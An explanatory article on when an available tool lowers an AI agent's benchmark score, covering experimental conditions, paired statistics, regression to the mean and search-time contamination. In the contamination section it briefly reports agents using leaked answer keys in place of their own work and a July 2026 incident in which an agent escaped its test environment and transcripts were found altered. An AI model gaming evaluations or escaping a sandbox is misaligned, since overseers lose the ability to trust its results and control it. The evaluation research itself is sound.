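# When an available tool lowers an AI agent's score: distraction, unnecessary calls and the cost of tool access

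## What does it mean for an available tool to hurt?

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers extend it with tools, which are outside functions, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a web search, that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. A model that works through a task in steps using tools is called an AI agent. Tools handle tasks that text prediction does badly or cannot do at all, such as doing exact arithmetic on long numbers or looking up today's share prices. Developers usually assume that adding a tool can only help.

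The assumption often holds, but not always. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models the same school arithmetic problems with and without access to tools. Most models scored higher with tools on problems they usually failed, and lower on problems they usually solved.

### One question, from definition to answer

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's GPT models, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. Before anyone asks the question, the developer writes a tool definition, a short text that gives the tool's name (get_weather), its purpose and the arguments it accepts, here a location. The harness is the software that presents tools to the model, runs the model's calls and returns the results. It adds the definition to the model's context, the full text the model works from. OpenAI's software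 puts it in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. At this stage the tool is only extra text to the model. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, describes much the same procedure.

When the question arrives, the model can answer in words or write a call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as get_weather with Paris as the location. Anthropic's *How tool use works* points out that the model never runs anything itself. The harness reads the call, runs the function and receives a result, say 25 degrees Celsius. It then sends the definition, the question, the call and the result back to the model. The model then either makes another call or answers that it is 25 degrees in Paris. On a long task, this cycle may repeat many times.

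### Three conditions

To find out whether a tool hurts, an experimenter gives the same model the same tasks under different conditions. In the no-tool condition, the context contains no tool definition. In the tool-available condition, it contains one, and the model can choose whether to call the tool. In the forced-call condition, the model has to call it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models under all three conditions.

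The settings that companies offer developers only roughly match these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a setting that forbids calls but keeps the tool on the list. According to the token counts in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, this setting adds as much hidden prompt text on Claude models as free choice does, so a true no-tool condition must also remove the tool's definition. On the Claude models that accept forced calls, the response begins with the call and skips any reasoning that might have come before it. The newest Claude models reject forced calls with an error.

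### Need, utility and the two ways an answer can flip

Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility, two properties that are easily confused. A model needs the tool on a task if it fails to reach an acceptable answer without it. The tool's utility is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it on the same task. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model scores s without the tool, utility can range only from −s to 1 − s. When a model already answers perfectly, the tool therefore cannot raise its score but could lower it by up to a full point.

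Whether a model needs a tool call depends only on the model and the task, but the call's utility also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it. A needed call can therefore be useless, as when a search finds nothing relevant.

An unnecessary call is a call on a task that the model reliably solves without the tool. Establishing reliability takes more than one run. Zeng and colleagues drew eight no-tool answers per problem and classed a problem as simple if at least half were correct. An earlier paper, *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), defines the overuse rate as α × β, where α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools and β is the share of those on which it still makes a call when tools are available. A model that solves 80% of questions unaided and makes calls on half of those has an overuse rate of 40%. The rate includes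 unnecessary calls whatever their cause, and many of them leave a correct answer correct.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a repair is a task answered wrongly without the tool and correctly with it, and an induced error is the reverse. The change in the number of correct answers is repairs minus induced errors, so it can be small even when both are numerous. Neither count establishes that the tool caused the change. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) warns that such counts cannot distinguish a tool that helped from one that happened to coincide with a correct answer.

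Graded scores can also rise or fall when a tool is used. Wu and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and graded the factual accuracy of each description as low, medium or high. On the 350 entities where the model scored low or medium without web search, forcing it to search improved 44% of the descriptions. On the 150 where it already scored high, forcing it to search made 32% worse. The average score still rose from 0.61 to 0.76, so the average alone doesn't show that search made some descriptions worse.

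The team also computed the score of a policy with perfect hindsight, which takes the better of the two outcomes on each entity. For GPT-OSS-120B, that policy scores 0.81. Subtracting the model's scores without and with search from 0.81 shows that forced search added 0.20 on the entities it helped and took away 0.05 on those it harmed, both averaged over all 500 entities. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, the gain was 0.09 and the loss 0.08, so its score barely changed, from 0.85 without search to 0.86 with it. Some of that gain and loss is probably noise, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that varies its answers from run to run, and the hindsight policy takes the better outcome even when the difference is luck.

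### A lower score and a higher bill

A tool can also waste money and time without lowering the average score. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched on 32% of the entities and averaged 0.85, the same as without search.

Listing a tool costs money even if the agent never calls it. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to each Claude Opus 5.5 request that lists a tool. The tool definitions, calls and results add more. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that tools accounted for 4–12% of the cost of a programming agent's run, even though the tools themselves were free, because their results re-enter the context and lead to further turns. A tool that doubles the bill without changing any answer wastes money, but it does not hurt in the sense of lowering the score.

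### Why a loss is surprising

Adding an option that an ideal decision-maker can ignore never lowers its expected value, because every earlier choice is still available. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the stronger result that someone who will act rationally on free evidence does at least as well, in expectation, by looking at it as by ignoring it. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

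The proof starts with A, the act with the highest expected value before the evidence comes in. After each possible piece of evidence, the decision-maker picks the act that is best given that evidence, which is at least as good as A because A is still available. When A's expected values after each possible piece of evidence are averaged, weighted by probability, the result is A's original expected value, so the same average for the informed choices cannot be lower.

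The proof assumes that the agent correctly weighs the tool's answer against what it already believes, as an invented example shows. A model assigns a 70% probability to answer X and 30% to answer Y, and these probabilities are accurate. If a lookup tool returns the right answer 90% of the time, following it raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 90%. Now suppose the tool is right only 60% of the time. When it returns Y, an ideal reasoner combines that result with its earlier probabilities, finds that X is still more likely (about 61%), and stays with X. Its accuracy remains 70%, the same as without the tool. A model that simply adopts whatever the tool returns is right only 60% of the time, ten points lower than without the tool.

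The theorem therefore assumes that the evidence is free, that the decision-maker chooses the act with the highest expected value, and that it revises its beliefs by conditionalization, which means replacing the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given what it has learned. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the result to L. J. Savage as well as Good and extends it to evidence that is itself uncertain. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, denies that the conclusion is true in general and examines the proof's assumptions to find where it fails.

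### What a model has to get right

A language model may not meet those conditions. To do at least as well with a tool as without it, the model has to do several things that the ideal decision-maker does automatically.

The model must treat the tool's definition as optional and otherwise work as it would without the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Get in the Way* that a single unneeded tool could lower a model's score even when the model rarely called it.

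An agent with a tool must judge whether to call it. In the entity test by Wu and colleagues, a small Llama model searched every time, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model never searched unless forced to, even though searching raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

The agent must then write a valid call. Anthropic warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a Claude model may guess one, such as New York. If the guess is wrong, the tool will return accurate weather for the wrong place. Unfamiliar formats can also cause errors. *Better Models Worse Tools*, a blog post from July 2026, suggests that training in a harness that quietly corrects malformed calls puts little pressure on a model to follow a stricter or different format elsewhere. This is a conjecture about training, based on experience with coding tools.

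Finally, it must weigh the result, which is where the credulous model in the example went wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and identified 309 calls in which the tool's output was wrong and the agent had the right answer beforehand. The agent's answer was wrong after 43 of those calls (13.9%). The figure is rough, because another model did the labelling and two labelling runs disagreed on 35% of the cases. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models noticed the fault 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials that had no fault.

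### Where the change in score comes from

A simple identity helps to locate a loss. Take every run in the tool-available condition and sort the runs by whether the model made a call. For each group, compare the score with the no-tool score on the same tasks. Then:

change in score = (share of runs without a call × change on those runs) + (share of runs with a call × change on those runs)

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions once without a tool and once with a tool available. In the second round, it calls the tool on 400 of them.

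| Runs in the tool-available condition | Number | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Change | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a call | 600 | 540 (90%) | 504 (84%) | −6 points | 0.6 × −6 = −3.6 |
| With a call | 400 | 240 (60%) | 260 (65%) | +5 points | 0.4 × 5 = +2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 764 (76.4%) | −1.6 points | −1.6 |

Suppose that in 1,000 runs, those where the model called the tool contain 60 repairs and 40 induced errors, and those where it didn't contain 12 repairs and 48 induced errors. Runs with a call gain 20 correct answers and runs without one lose 36, so the score falls by 16 answers, or 1.6 points. The whole loss comes from runs where the model never called the tool. The tool's results can't explain the 12 repairs in those runs. They may be luck, since a model doesn't always give the same answer when asked the same question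 twice.

The model called the tool on the harder questions, and it scored 5 points higher on them than it did without the tool. The no-tool column is essential for seeing this, because in the tool-available runs alone, accuracy was 65% after a call and 84% without one, and a reader might blame the calls for the 19-point gap.

The identity shows where a loss occurs but not why. A tool's presence can change an answer even if the model never calls it, because the tool's definition is text in the context. The calling procedure can lower accuracy because the model has to fit its work into a fixed format and a back-and-forth with the harness. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "tool-use tax" in *Are Tools All We Need?*. The returned result can be wrong or irrelevant and replace a correct answer. The number of tools can also matter, because each one adds a definition to read and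 another option to consider; OpenAI suggests, as a soft rule, offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn. On runs without a call, only the presence of tools and their number can cause a loss, whereas on runs with a call, any of the four can.

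## Which comparison shows that a tool has hurt?

Before looking for the cause of a loss, an experimenter has to show that the score fell. This means comparing the same model's scores with and without the tool available, changing only the tool definition. The task wording, scoring, sampling settings (which control the randomness of the answers) and budget of tokens, turns and time stay the same. In a test of this kind, Paturi and colleagues gave six models the same 500 questions with and without a tool, and the prompt did not tell the models to use or avoid it.

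Whether to use the same prompt with and without a tool depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring all outputs the same way in every case. Its advice on prompts varies with the aim, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. Someone testing whether adding a search tool lowers the score should keep the prompt fixed, but someone choosing between an agent with search and an agent without it may tune the prompt for each. A tool that lowers the score under a fixed prompt could raise it when each agent has a tuned prompt.

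Equal budgets also need care, because tool calls and their results use up tokens and time. A limit that no run reaches without the tool may cut off some runs with it. Some runs also return no answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), one search agent returned no answer to 121 of 2,500 questions, even with one hour and five tries for each, while another returned an answer to every question. An experimenter can count such failures as wrong or drop those tasks from both conditions, so that both are scored on the same tasks.

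### Removing a tool and forbidding it

Telling a model not to use a tool leaves the tool's definition in the context, as does the setting that forbids calls. The instruction also adds text to the context, and the model may not obey it. Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, note that models sometimes made no call even when the prompt explicitly told them to, so they may also ignore an instruction not to make one.

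Paturi and colleagues tested the effect of telling models that tools were optional and that they should answer from their own knowledge when the tool did not fit the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% of the questions correctly with no tool, 23.4% with an unneeded tool available, and 64.4% with both the tool and the instruction. An experimenter who used 64.4% as the baseline would have measured a loss of 41 points instead of 76.

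Switching a tool off also may not remove it completely. Han and colleagues created their no-search condition by emptying the list of websites the agents could search. This keeps web pages out of the context, but an agent built around search may still include instructions for searching.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model attempts 500 tasks once without a tool and once with it available.

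| | Correct with the tool | Wrong with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 380 | 40 | 420 (84%) |
| Wrong without the tool | 20 | 60 | 80 (16%) |
| Total | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) | 500 |

The score falls by 4 points, from 84% to 80%. The uncertainty in that drop can be calculated from the difference on each task, which is −1 if the tool run lost a correct answer, +1 if it gained one and 0 otherwise. The differences average −20/500 = −0.04, and their variance is 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184. The standard error of the average is therefore √(0.1184/500) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which puts the loss between about 1 and 7 points.

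A sign test is simpler and gives a similar answer. If the tool made no difference, the 60 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, like 60 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then occur a little over 1% of the time.

Both calculations depend on comparing each task's results with and without the tool. If the experimenter treated the two percentages as scores on separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the interval would run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. Because that interval includes zero, the same data would not show a loss. Pairing helps because both runs use the same tasks, so variation in task difficulty cancels in the differences.

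*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing and repeated answers help on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions. If each model answers once and the analysis doesn't pair their results by question, two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

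Many published comparisons give no interval. For those, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of questions. For a score of 84% on 500 questions, that is 1.6 points, close to the value above, so a difference of less than about 3 points would be in doubt. The rule is based on many pairs of different models, so it is only a rough guide for comparing one model with and without a tool.

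### How many answers flip by chance

The experimenter can repeat the no-tool condition to measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check, a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where no true effect exists.

Suppose the no-tool rerun in the invented example loses 24 of the 420 correct answers and corrects 22 of the 80 wrong ones. Then 46 answers flip with no tool involved, compared with 60 when the tool is added. Chance alone could account for all 20 repairs and about 24 of the 40 induced errors, but these counts don't show which errors are the other 16. The rerun barely changes the score, from 420 to 418, because two runs of the same condition are interchangeable and their losses and gains cancel on average.

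Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition and reported no confidence intervals. When they made the unneeded tool available, 1,056 answers that had been correct became wrong. Without the tool, the six models had made only 55 errors in 3,000 answers. By the same symmetry, a second run without the tool would on average produce as many new errors as new correct answers, and only those 55 wrong answers could become correct. Chance should therefore account for at most about 55 of the 1,056 losses.

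Detecting smaller effects requires repeated runs. Wang divides the variance into prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions tested. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise, but this was the larger part in most of the comparisons Wang examined. Lowering the randomness setting or fixing the random seed is a fragile substitute because it works only for exactly the same model.

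The rerun in the invented example can be used to estimate both parts of the variance. The 46 flips in 500 tasks correspond to a variance of 0.092. If runs with the tool vary about as much as runs without it, then 0.092 of the total 0.1184 is prediction noise, and the remaining 0.026 reflects real differences between tasks in how much the tool helps or harms. With eight runs per task in each condition, the prediction part shrinks to 0.0115, and the margin of error falls from 3.0 points to 1.7.

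Treating eight runs of 500 tasks as 4,000 independent tasks makes the confidence interval far too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites work by Evan Miller showing that a correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. This can be corrected by averaging each task's runs first and then calculating the standard error across tasks. Near-duplicate tasks should also count as a group. For instance, the 50 indefinite-integration questions in the test by Paturi and colleagues include only 43 distinct ones.

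Whether data noise belongs in the interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Its intervals for the wider population are larger because they allow for the choice of questions. A company that cares only about its own list of 500 checks can leave data noise out, but the interval has to include it if the claim is that a tool hurts on school arithmetic in general.

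An interval that includes zero does not show that a tool is harmless, because the test may be too small. At the noise level of the invented example, with one run per condition, a test would need about 2,350 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2 points. To show that a tool does no harm, an evaluator should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 1 point, and check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

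Testing many combinations raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of four models compared in all six possible pairs. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% if the tests are independent, and was about 19% in a simulation. An experimenter who tries one tool on six models also makes six comparisons, and should either name the main one in advance or correct for the number of comparisons.

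### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Zeng and colleagues reported that tools were mostly harmful on easy problems and helpful on hard ones. This is plausible, but sorting the tasks by difficulty can produce the same pattern even when the tool has no effect.

Imagine 1,000 tasks on each of which a model succeeds exactly half the time. The experimenter runs each task eight times without a tool and labels it simple if at least four runs succeed. The experimenter then adds a tool that has no effect at all and runs each task eight more times. The expected results are:

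| Group | Tasks | First eight runs | Next eight runs | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 637 | 61% | 50% | −11 points |
| Hard | 363 | 31% | 50% | +19 points |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The tasks are equally difficult, and only luck in the earlier runs sorted them into the simple and hard groups. That luck does not carry over to new runs, so both groups return to their true rate of 50%, an effect called regression to the mean. An experimenter who trusted the table would conclude that the tool harms simple tasks and helps hard ones.

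In their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues used this same cut-off, and they used the same runs both to sort the problems and as the no-tool baseline. How much this distorts the result depends on how many problems lie near the cut-off. A problem with a true success rate of 95% almost always enters the simple group, and its average there is still 95%. One with a true rate of 70% averages 72% in the simple group, but in about 6% of cases it lands in the hard group, where it averages 35% and will then seem to improve by 35 points on the next runs. Regression to the mean can explain little of a large loss on simple problems when the model's baseline there is close to 100%, but gains on the hard problems are more suspect.

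To avoid regression to the mean, an experimenter can sort the tasks on one set of runs and take the baseline from another, for example with eight no-tool runs for sorting, eight fresh ones for the baseline and eight with the tool. A very large number of sorting runs also works, because chance then has little effect on the sorting. In a second analysis, Zeng and colleagues sorted problems by 1,024 no-tool runs each, which puts the standard error of a problem's success rate at no more than 1.6 percentage points. They still found losses on problems that the models nearly always solved unaided, so regression to the mean cannot fully explain them.

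### Looking only at runs with a call

Researchers who want to study the effect of tool calls may exclude runs without any. Song and colleagues did this in MCPGauge, which tests models given tools through MCP, the common standard for connecting the two. They added instructions to the prompts telling the model to call tools, then analysed only the cases in which it did. The average accuracy loss they report, 9.5%, therefore describes prompted calls in those cases and does not measure the effect of making the tools available.

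Selecting runs in this way can make a helpful tool look harmful, even if the tasks are the same in both conditions. In another invented case, a model without a tool finds a good approach to a task in half of its runs and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other half it gets stuck and succeeds in 30%, so its overall score is 60%. When a tool is available, the model calls it only when stuck, which raises success in those runs from 30% to 50% and the overall score to 70%. Yet the runs with a call score 10 points below the no-tool average, because that average includes the runs that went well from the start.

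This also limits what we can learn from splitting the runs by whether the model called the tool. In the example, the score changes by −10 points in runs with a call and by +30 in runs without one. Each group makes up half the runs, so the changes average to the correct overall figure of +10. But the tool did not cause a loss in the first group or a gain in the second. The experimenter has to compare all tool-available runs with all no-tool runs to measure the effect of access. Medical researchers do the same when they count every patient in the group to which a trial assigned them, including those who never took the drug. The experimenter can measure the effect of calling with the forced-call condition, in which the model no longer chooses which runs include a call.

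### Comparing different tasks

Comparisons between different tasks have a similar problem. If a developer gives an agent search only for questions that seem to need it, those questions will probably be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't show whether search helped or hurt. Adjusting for a difficulty label may not be enough. When NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' labels.

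Comparing scores on different questions can also hide a tool's benefit. Han and colleagues studied search agents that found copies of a benchmark online, with answers. On GPQA, the agents did no better on questions where they had found a copy than on the others. The team then reran the questions where a copy had turned up, with the website that hosted the copies blocked. Comparing the two runs on the same questions showed that one agent, Sonar Deep Research, had benefited from the copies.

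### When search finds the answer key

Han and colleagues use the term search-time contamination for cases where the agent retrieves material derived from the test, such as a question with its answer. This raises the score only when the tool is available, so it can hide a loss. Suppose that a search tool lowers the score by 4 points on 95% of tasks and supplies leaked answers to the other 5%, all of which the model would otherwise fail. The overall score rises by about 1 point, even though search lowers the score on the tasks without leaked answers.

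The team tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The agents retrieved copies of just over 3% of the questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In some cases an agent dropped its own calculation and used the published answer. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the whole score. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on this test, so this leak explains little of the gain, though other sites may have contributed more.

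Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked six medical benchmarks for leaks from any website. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent found pages containing both question and answer for nearly a quarter of the items. It scored 87% with search and 72% without, but part of that gain is suspect because of the leaks.

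The same researchers estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related page came up (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and those three can account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may come from a difference in difficulty.

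A high rate of leaks does not necessarily inflate a score much. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have changed the result. A page that contains the right answer is also not always a leak, since search is meant to find such pages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of them, but only 13.8% also had a close match to the question's wording.

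The best correction is to remove the leak and run the affected tasks again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. With the leaks removed, the agents still solved 8 of them, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 flagged answers remained correct. Marking all the flagged answers wrong would have overcorrected in both cases.

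Restricting a search to pages from before the test's publication is less reliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) tested the date filters of two search engines on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Pages that passed the filter revealed the outcome directly for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Forecasts made with the leaky pages had an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.24 with leak-free pages.

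Tools other than web search can also expose answers. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a programming agent that finds the official fix in a project's version history. Such a leak depends on what one model did in one run, so benchmark makers cannot rule it out in advance, and the experimenter has to check the transcripts. Even the transcripts may not be enough if an agent breaks out of its test environment, as happened in a July 2026 incident in which investigators found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues do not consider it a safeguard to tell the agent not to look up answers, because this relies on the agent to obey.

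### What a report should state

Published evaluations often omit the details needed for these checks. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine model releases and evaluation papers, and only 13% of the documents stated the budget and effort allowed for getting good answers out of the model. That figure is approximate because the coders often disagreed. Official guidance is recent. NIST opened a draft guide for public comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July. The Network's guide doesn't cover problems specific to agents, which are left to other documents, but many of its practices still apply, such as choosing the number of tasks and runs for adequate statistical power and recording every change to the procedure.

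For a claim that a tool helped or hurt, a report should state at least:

- the exact model, prompts, tool definitions, sampling settings and limits on tokens, turns and time, and whether the no-tool condition removed the definition or only prevented calls;
- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task in each condition, and the treatment of runs that returned no answer;
- the score in each condition over all runs, the number of repairs and induced errors, and the paired difference with a 95% interval that groups repeated runs of a task;
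- the number of answers that flipped in a no-tool rerun;
- the share of runs with a call;
- the rule for any split into easy and hard tasks, the runs used to make the split, and the number of comparisons tried;
- for any tool that could reach the answers, the sites or files blocked, the method of checking transcripts, the number of leaks found, and the score after rerunning the affected tasks without them.

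## On which tasks and with which interfaces has an added tool lowered the score?

Researchers have found that adding a tool can lower scores on school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and questions about images. Tools have also raised scores on the same kinds of task with other models or harnesses. Whether a tool helps depends on how well the model does without it, how well the model uses it, and how the harness presents the tool and its results.

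### School arithmetic with a Python interpreter

Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The tool was a Python interpreter, which runs short programs the model writes. Each model first attempted each problem eight times without the tool, and the researchers used these runs to sort the problems into simple and complex ones for that model. It then made eight attempts at each problem with the tool available.

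On simple problems, six large models from leading companies fell from an average of 93.2% to 86.4%. Four models that had learned to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers) fell from 93.2% to 89.9%. Six general-purpose open models fell from 95.8% to 81.3%, mostly because two small Llama models lost 28 and 49 points, while the four Qwen models lost 2.5 points on average. On complex problems, the three groups gained 29.6, 10.8 and 1.5 points, respectively.

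Regression to the mean exaggerates these losses and gains because those no-tool runs also served as the baseline. The last column of the table removes this distortion by combining the two groups, weighting each by its number of problems.

| Model | Simple problems, without → with tool | Complex problems, without → with tool | All problems, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
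| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 → 79.7 | 16.9 → 52.8 | 85.5 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 → 97.6 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 77.3 → 34.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 → 96.9 | 19.3 → 52.7 | 82.0 → 92.0 |

Of the 15 models for which Zeng and colleagues give group sizes, 13 score lower overall with the interpreter. GPT-5.2's score drops by 3.8 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference on this many problems is about 0.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

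Gemini 3 Pro's overall result depended on the mix of problems. The model lost 11.5 points on 1,123 simple problems, equivalent to 129 correct answers, and gained 51 points on 196 complex ones, equivalent to 100. Complex problems made up 15% of the test. With the same gains and losses, a share above about 18% would have raised the overall score.

Only two models gained overall, SimpleTIR-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither gain clearly shows that the tool helped. SimpleTIR-7B is one of the four models trained to use an interpreter, and its training filtered out runs with empty turns, which indirectly discourages pointless calls. It scored 92.0% with the interpreter, about the same as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored without one (91.6%). Part of its gain may therefore come from a low score without the interpreter, because it had come to rely on it.

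Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 36% to 70%. The 36% is less than half the no-tool score of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, on the same problems, so something probably went wrong in the baseline, such as the software failing to find Haiku's final answer.

### Sorting by 1,024 runs

In their second analysis, which used 1,024 no-tool runs per problem, Zeng and colleagues combined GSM8K with problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

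The interpreter began to lower the score on problems that a model already solved more than about 70% of the time for Qwen2.5-32B, 80% for Qwen3-8B and 90% for ReTool-32B, another of the models trained to use an interpreter. The largest gains came on problems that the model solved only occasionally, 20–40% of the time for Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B and 10–30% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these groups were tiny, with five problems or fewer in one case, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

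Qwen2.5-7B and the two Llamas scored lower with the interpreter at every level of difficulty. In the first analysis, Qwen2.5-7B had appeared to gain 14 points on complex problems, but regression to the mean would produce a false gain like this. The loss on problems that models nearly always solve is the firmer finding because it appears in both analyses.

### Competition mathematics

If only difficulty mattered, the interpreter should have helped more on AIME, where most models fail many problems unaided. It did for the four models trained to use one. With the simple and complex groups recombined as before, SimpleTIR-7B rose from 14% to 37% on the 60 problems, ReTool-32B from 18% to 33%, ReTool-7B from 4% to 19% and ZeroTIR-7B from 6% to 11%.

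All six large models scored lower. Four of them lost 3 points or less, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on a test of this size. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80% to 70%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 48%.

GPT-5.2 failed nearly half of its attempts with Python on 50 problems that it had solved almost every time without it. A fault in the connection between model and interpreter, or in how the software collected final answers, would explain a drop this large more easily than poor decisions about when to run code. Zeng and colleagues removed some results because requests to the models had failed, which left GPT-5.2 with 54 problems.

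Scores also seem to depend heavily on the setup. The main GSM8K comparison implies a score of 87.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with the interpreter, but elsewhere Zeng and colleagues list it at 60.7% with tools. That gap is larger than most of the losses they attribute to tools. Their results are good evidence that adding an interpreter can lower a score, but weak evidence of how much a given model would lose in a different harness.

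### Looking things up through MCP

In MCPGauge, Song and colleagues gave six commercial models tasks from 25 existing datasets and access to 30 sets of tools connected through MCP. Most of the sets were for finding information, including web search, Wikipedia, the Wolfram Alpha calculation service and the programming forum Stack Overflow.

The 9.5% average loss varied by type of task. Scores fell by 1.4% on tasks where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, by 10.2% on reasoning questions (mostly from school, university-entrance and law exams), and by 17.0% on programming. These are relative changes, so a drop from 80% to 72% counts as 10%. Song and colleagues' published scores for the two programming tests imply a smaller relative fall of about 14%, or 11 percentage points.

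Qwen-2.5 accounts for almost half of the points lost on programming. It fell from 82% to 61% on HumanEval and from 79% to 38% on MBPP, a similar set of basic Python problems. DeepSeek-V3 lost only 2 points on each, which is within the noise on a test as small as HumanEval.

GPT-4 improved by 4.2% on reasoning and 1.4% on programming. Its largest gain was on competition mathematics problems, where it rose from 39% without tools to 65% with them. On the same problems, Qwen-2.5 fell from 60% to 40% and Llama-4 from 72% to 55%. GPT-4 had the lowest score without tools of the six models on these problems and therefore the most room to improve, but DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-3, which both scored 58% without tools, barely changed.

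These figures cover only prompted calls, so a model that was free to ignore the tools might lose less. Counting only these calls may also affect the models unequally. On a separate set of prompts that explicitly asked for tool use, GPT-4 complied only 11% of the time on the first turn, while Llama-4 always complied. If GPT-4 complied as rarely on the benchmark tasks, its scores with tools come from a small and possibly unusual share of them.

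The tools were also a poor match for some of the tasks. The HumanEval and MBPP tasks are to write short, self-contained functions, and a model that can do this gains little from a forum search. A tool that runs the code and reports errors would address a different weakness, so the 17% figure is weak evidence about programming agents that can test their own work.

### One model in several harnesses

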